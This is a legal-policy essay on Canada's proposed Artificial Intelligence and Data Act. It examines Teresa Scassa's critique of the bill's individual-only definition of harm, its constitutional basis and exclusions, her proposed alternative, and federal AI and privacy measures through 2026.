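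AIDA already had some of this difficulty because its definition of biased output covered combinations of grounds. If a company sorts 1,000 applicants by five traits with two categories each, it gets 32 groups of about 31 people. If it interviews 10 per cent of applicants, each group would get about three interviews, too few to distinguish bias from chance. A regulator would have to tell the company which groups to examine and how much data to collect.

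Thomasen acknowledged a tension between protecting groups and letting the industry flourish, but expected regulations and instructions from the minister to settle the details, much as the Privacy Commissioner's guidance does for businesses. This could work if the law required companies to take defined steps without holding them responsible for every social effect of their products. Clause 8 already took this approach. The Government of Canada explained that a company prosecuted for breaching such a duty could defend itself by showing it had taken due care.

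The steps would have to differ with the harm. A hiring software company could compare selection rates and correct unexplained gaps. A social media company could count how often its system recommended false information about where or when to vote, and test whether a change to the system reduced that number, although it could not measure the effect on the election result. A trading firm could limit how much its software sold in a falling market and report its selling rules to a financial regulator, which would then have to work out what would happen if all the firms sold at once.

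## Constitutional limits, private-sector scope and Scassa's alternative

Even a better definition of harm would have protected only the people affected by systems that AIDA covered. The bill left out most government systems and the systems of companies that did business in only one province. Scassa attributes these gaps to the constitution, which splits lawmaking between Parliament and the provinces, and to Canada's habit of regulating governments and businesses separately.

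### Clause 4 and the division of powers

Under the Constitution Act, 1867, Parliament makes laws on trade and commerce and on crime, while the provinces control "property and civil rights", which includes most private law. As Administrative Law Matters explains in *Regulatory Authority in Canada*, courts have to read these powers as one scheme and balance them. Otherwise, the trade power could let Parliament regulate almost any contract.

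The trade power has had two branches since an 1881 ruling. According to the Library of Parliament's *Parliament's General Trade and Commerce Power* (2018), one covers interprovincial and international trade, and the other, the general branch, covers aspects of trade that apply to the entire country.

Federal digital laws already relied on this power. That is why the existing private-sector privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), applies only to commercial activity. Quebec announced a constitutional challenge to PIPEDA in 2003 but later abandoned the case. In 2020 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld Canada's anti-spam law under the general branch.

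Clause 4 gave AIDA two purposes: to regulate "international and interprovincial trade and commerce in artificial intelligence systems" through common requirements across Canada, and to prohibit conduct that "may result in serious harm to individuals or harm to their interests". The first purpose resembles the cross-border branch of the trade power, although Scassa describes it as a claim to the general branch.

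The second purpose resembles criminal law, but Scassa argues that it depended on the trade power. The offences punished failures to meet obligations that came with a "regulated activity", which the bill defined as one carried out in the course of international or interprovincial trade. Scassa therefore calls the trade power the "backbone" of the bill.

This is true of the offences in Part 1 of AIDA but less clearly of those in Part 2, which the lawyer Barry Sookman reproduces in a commentary on the bill. Clause 38 covered using illegally obtained personal information to build or run AI systems, and clause 39 covered systems that caused serious harm. Both began with "every person", and neither mentioned trade or a regulated activity. Prosecutors could apparently have charged a developer who sold only within one province, and the government would probably have needed the criminal law power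 to defend the charge. But the duties to find and reduce risks were all in Part 1, so they depended on trade.

### Which companies the bill would have covered

PIPEDA applies when an organization handles personal data in the course of commercial activity. AIDA would have applied earlier, while a company was still designing a system and there might be no transaction to classify as commercial. Scassa concludes that coverage would have depended on the organization itself, which would have had to be a for-profit entity with customers in Canada outside its home province or country.

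On this test, AIDA would have covered a Toronto company that sold ranking software to employers in Manitoba, but not a competitor whose customers were all in Ontario, even if both products disadvantaged the same group. A company in California would have come under the bill once its system reached Canadian customers, possibly long after it was designed.

Scassa inferred this test, and the bill's definitions did not mention profit. A charity that licensed software to clinics across the country might also have been engaged in interprovincial trade.

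Mondaq's *Primer on AI regulation in Canada* describes AIDA's territorial scope as similar to PIPEDA's, but Scassa considers the similarities superficial. PIPEDA covers commercial activity within a province unless the province has a substantially similar law, as Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia do. AIDA had no rule extending it to activity within a province, so it would not have applied to purely local businesses.

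In other respects AIDA could have reached further than PIPEDA. Its duties fell mainly on suppliers, so they would presumably have applied to systems sold to non-profits, political parties and some government agencies, even though these customers were not businesses. If regulations had classified voter-targeting software as high-impact, its supplier would have had to check it for biased output before selling it to a party.

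### Governments and security agencies

Clause 3 of AIDA excluded federal government institutions. Scassa assumes that a company supplying a department would still have had duties while it designed and developed the system. The department would have had none, and AIDA would not have applied to a system that the department's own staff built. The same was probably true of provincial governments, because federal law cannot constitutionally regulate their in-house activities.

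The clause also excluded anything under the direction or control of the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, or the head of the Communications Security Establishment, which handles signals intelligence. Cabinet could have added the heads of other federal or provincial agencies by regulation.

Scassa objects that this exclusion covered uses unrelated to security. In 2020 the Department of National Defence contracted for an AI application to help with hiring. The *Globe and Mail* later reported that, according to the federal privacy commissioner, the department had skirted federal rules in using AI. AIDA would not have applied to such a tool as long as the minister controlled it, though it could have applied to a bank's hiring software. The European Union's draft AI Act had a narrower exception, for systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes".

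Scassa accepts that governments may need different rules from businesses, but points out that the two sets of rules can still be coordinated. The EU's data protection regulation covers both sectors, and Quebec reformed its public-sector and private-sector privacy laws together in 2021. The law firm McInnes Cooper (2025) went further and argued that future AI legislation should include all organizations. It considered government use of AI inherently riskier than use by a bank or grocery store, because some government decisions are a matter of life or death.

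The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making filled part of the gap, but it did not apply to provincial governments. Each province and territory would have had to write rules for its own public sector and for AI activity entirely within its borders. Ontario was already consulting on a framework in 2023.

The boundary could be hard to locate in health care. The government's 2023 amendments listed health care as a high-impact class, but Scassa told a legal symposium that November that federal legislation would not cover it because it was "purely provincial", as National Magazine reported in *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI*. Her argument is convincing for a system that a hospital builds and uses itself, but a company selling diagnostic software to hospitals in several provinces would seem to meet her own test for coverage.

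### Whether the constitution required an individual definition

Scassa attributes the bill's definition of harm to ideology and its limited scope to legal structure. Legal structure might also explain the definition, if a federal law about harm to communities would have intruded on provincial powers, but the Supreme Court's decisions offer little support for this explanation.

Lee (2012) describes Parliament's power over cross-border trade as well established. The general branch is harder to use, and in *General Motors v. City National Leasing* (1989) the Supreme Court set out five considerations for deciding whether a law falls within it:

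- whether the law is part of a general regulatory scheme
- whether a regulatory agency oversees the scheme
- whether the law concerns trade as a whole rather than a particular industry
- whether the provinces, alone or together, would lack the constitutional power to pass it
- whether leaving out a province would jeopardize the scheme

AIDA could reasonably claim to meet the third point because it applied across industries. The fourth was harder to meet, since provinces already regulate most employment and many services. None of the five points concerns whether a law protects individuals or groups.

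In 2011 the Court unanimously found that the trade power did not support a proposed federal Securities Act, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies explains in *Reference re Securities Act (2011)*. The judges objected to federal control of the day-to-day regulation of securities, but accepted that Parliament could address systemic risks to the country's capital markets. In 2018 the Court approved a narrower draft law that did so.

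Systemic risk, such as the risk of a crash caused by many firms' trading software, is a societal harm in Smuha's sense. In securities law, then, Parliament had a stronger claim to protect the market as a whole than to regulate an individual investor's dealings with a broker. A definition of harm that included damage to the national economy would have fitted this reasoning at least as well as one limited to individuals.

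The criminal law power requires a prohibition, a penalty and a public purpose such as health or safety, but not an individual victim. In *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted environmental protection as such a purpose.

Scassa cites the Court's 2020 ruling on the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act as evidence that constitutional authority for laws on new technological risks can be hard to find. The Act makes it a crime to require a genetic test, or its results, as a condition of a contract or service. Five of the nine judges upheld it as criminal law, for two sets of reasons. Three relied on threats to autonomy, privacy and equality as well as public health. The other two relied on health, because people who feared discrimination might avoid useful tests. The four dissenting judges thought the Act really regulated contracts, especially for insurance and employment, and so fell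 under provincial authority.

People who avoid tests because they fear discrimination are like people who never apply for a job because they expect biased software to reject them. In both cases, discrimination affects people who have not yet dealt with the company. The ruling therefore suggests that Parliament could have criminalized some conduct because of its wider social effects. But the majority was narrow, so relying on criminal law for rules about hiring or insurance is risky however Parliament defines harm.

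The best argument for caution is a later Supreme Court decision. In October 2023 a majority of the Court found much of the federal Impact Assessment Act unconstitutional, partly because the effects it covered went beyond federal jurisdiction. McInnes Cooper called the decision a "fair warning" for AI legislation. The firm argued that Parliament has no jurisdiction over a computer science professor doing basic AI research at a Canadian university. A duty to prevent any harm to "society" might have led to a similar challenge.

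Still, the bill tied its duties to trade through the activities it regulated. Physical injury to one person has no closer connection to interprovincial trade than damage to a community's water supply, yet AIDA covered the injury. Adding communities to clause 5(1) would have left the trade requirement in place. Constitutional limits therefore explain whose losses counted much less well than they explain which companies and governments the bill could cover. This supports Scassa's decision to treat the two separately. Fear of litigation, as well as ideology, may have influenced the drafters, but the case law did not require them to leave communities out.

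Constitutional limits weaken one of Scassa's comparisons. The Directive, which mentions communities, applies to the federal government's own operations, so it did not require a power to regulate private companies.

### Scassa's alternative

Scassa recommended that the government scrap AIDA and consult properly on how to regulate AI. Under her proposal, the federal government would work with the provinces on shared norms and standards, which could address some issues that neither level of government could address alone. Existing regulators would get more money and new powers, particularly the competition, privacy and human rights commissioners. Regulators of transportation, health and finance might also need more authority over AI in their sectors.

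Scassa also wanted the government to consider having an independent agency, or a strengthened existing one, run a scheme like AIDA's. The bill's AI and Data Commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's department with no security of tenure. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, compare this arrangement to that of nuclear agencies that both promoted and regulated their industry. They argue that such dual roles inevitably favour promotion.

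The government had presented the bill as "agile" because regulations would be easier to change than a statute. Scassa replied that agility depends on a regulator that can experiment and learn, for instance through a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new products under supervision. At the 2023 symposium, she compared AIDA's agility to that of someone falling off a cliff. Leaving the rules to regulations also created a risk that the government would never make them. The anti-spam law that Parliament passed in 2010 included a right for individuals to sue, but 12 years later the government had still not made the regulations needed to bring that right into effect.

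These proposals concern who makes and enforces the rules, and Scassa's article does not offer a replacement for clause 5(1). Communities could have asked for one during consultation, but only if they had been included. Brandusescu and Sieber report that the industry department held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on Bill C-27 after introducing it, and that only nine were with members of civil society.

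Brandusescu and Sieber share Scassa's emphasis on participation, and also recommend accountability for governments and stronger rights for workers. They cite content moderators in poorer countries who have been traumatized by the work. AIDA's definition of harm included psychological harm, but clause 8 concerned harm from the use of a system, so it might not have covered the people who helped build the system. Widening the definition to include groups would not have solved that problem.

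In March 2026 LEAF, which Thomasen had represented before the House of Commons committee, made more demanding proposals in *Submission to the People's Consultation on AI* (Kim, Rajani and Bailey, 2026). LEAF calls for laws that bind both companies and the state, and for remedies for harm to "individuals and communities". It wants to ban some uses, including mass surveillance with facial recognition, and to require approval of other systems before anyone sells or uses them. A dedicated agency would investigate and impose penalties. These proposals address Scassa's criticism of the definition more directly than her own do, but one federal statute could not implement them all, because the provinces control their own institutions.

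### Amending the bill or starting again

Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute, who spoke at the same symposium as Scassa, wanted Parliament to keep and improve AIDA. According to National Magazine, Casovan agreed that the bill needed a clearer definition of high-impact systems but did not think this flaw should stop the bill. The same argument applies to the definition of harm. Parliament could have added communities to it in a few words, and companies would then have had a legal duty to look for effects on communities.

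Sookman, also on the panel, replied that starting again need not waste time. The government expected to spend at least two years after the bill passed on consultation and study to prepare the regulations, and he said it could use those years to consult and pass a better bill. That proved optimistic, since no comparable statute has replaced AIDA.

In theory, Casovan's approach would have been the quicker way to correct the definition. It would have done less about the minister's conflicting roles or the exclusion of government, because fixing those problems required changes to the bill's structure. Passing AIDA would not have guaranteed protection by now, because its main duties depended on regulations.

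### Canadian measures since AIDA

On 4 June 2026 the Government of Canada released *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In it, the minister reports more than 11,000 submissions to a national consultation and advice from a 28-member task force, which goes some way towards meeting Scassa's complaint about process. The first of the strategy's six pillars is "Protecting Canadians and Safeguarding our Democracy", and the minister also promises to protect culture and languages. These are shared interests, but a strategy does not create legal duties. The government aims to raise business adoption of AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034, so the tension between promotion and protection remains.

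The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) that the strategy pointed to targeted legislation on AI risks. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules, recognize privacy as a fundamental right and strengthen enforcement. Gowling WLG notes in *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* that the bill contains no AI-specific law like AIDA.

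Bill C-36 also departs from Scassa's advice to strengthen existing regulators. A new commissioner would take over private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, which could widen the division between public and private regulation. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues in *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* that many of the bill's supposed benefits, including the right of deletion and protections for children, restate existing law. A right of deletion protects the person who uses it but does not require a company to find out whether its system disadvantages a group.

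Bill C-34 includes a duty to label synthetic content, which could help protect the public from deception. Geist (2026) argues in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* that the duty does not fully address how to identify content that can mislead. Labels could benefit an entire electorate, but a labelling rule does not require anyone to assess damage to an election.

The government also held a consultation on AI transparency, which closed on 22 September 2026. In a submission, Geist called for a statute requiring companies to disclose their safety policies, the works in their training data and government demands for user data. Geist also predicted that Bill C-36 would probably not improve the transparency of automated decisions before 2030. A transparency law could help reveal group harm if it required companies to publish results such as selection rates by race or sex, but Geist's three main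 proposals do not include this.

None of these measures would restore AIDA's general duty to look for harm and bias in high-impact systems, let alone extend that duty to collective harm. The strategy recognizes interests that Canadians share, and the privacy bill and labelling duty may protect groups indirectly.

Scassa was still concerned about communities in a December 2026 interview for PolCommTech's *Privacy and AI with Teresa Scassa* (2026), explaining that AI can harm minority communities both by leaving them out of the data and by giving them no say in how others use it. Scassa also discussed the government's move away from legislating on AI's use of data, and said policymakers lacked urgency about updating privacy law.

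AIDA could have dealt with some consequences of missing data, such as a medical system misdiagnosing patients from a community absent from its training data, but it did not treat a community's lack of control over its data as a harm. Individual privacy rights do not fully solve this problem, because a member who deletes their own record cannot decide how a company uses other members' records.
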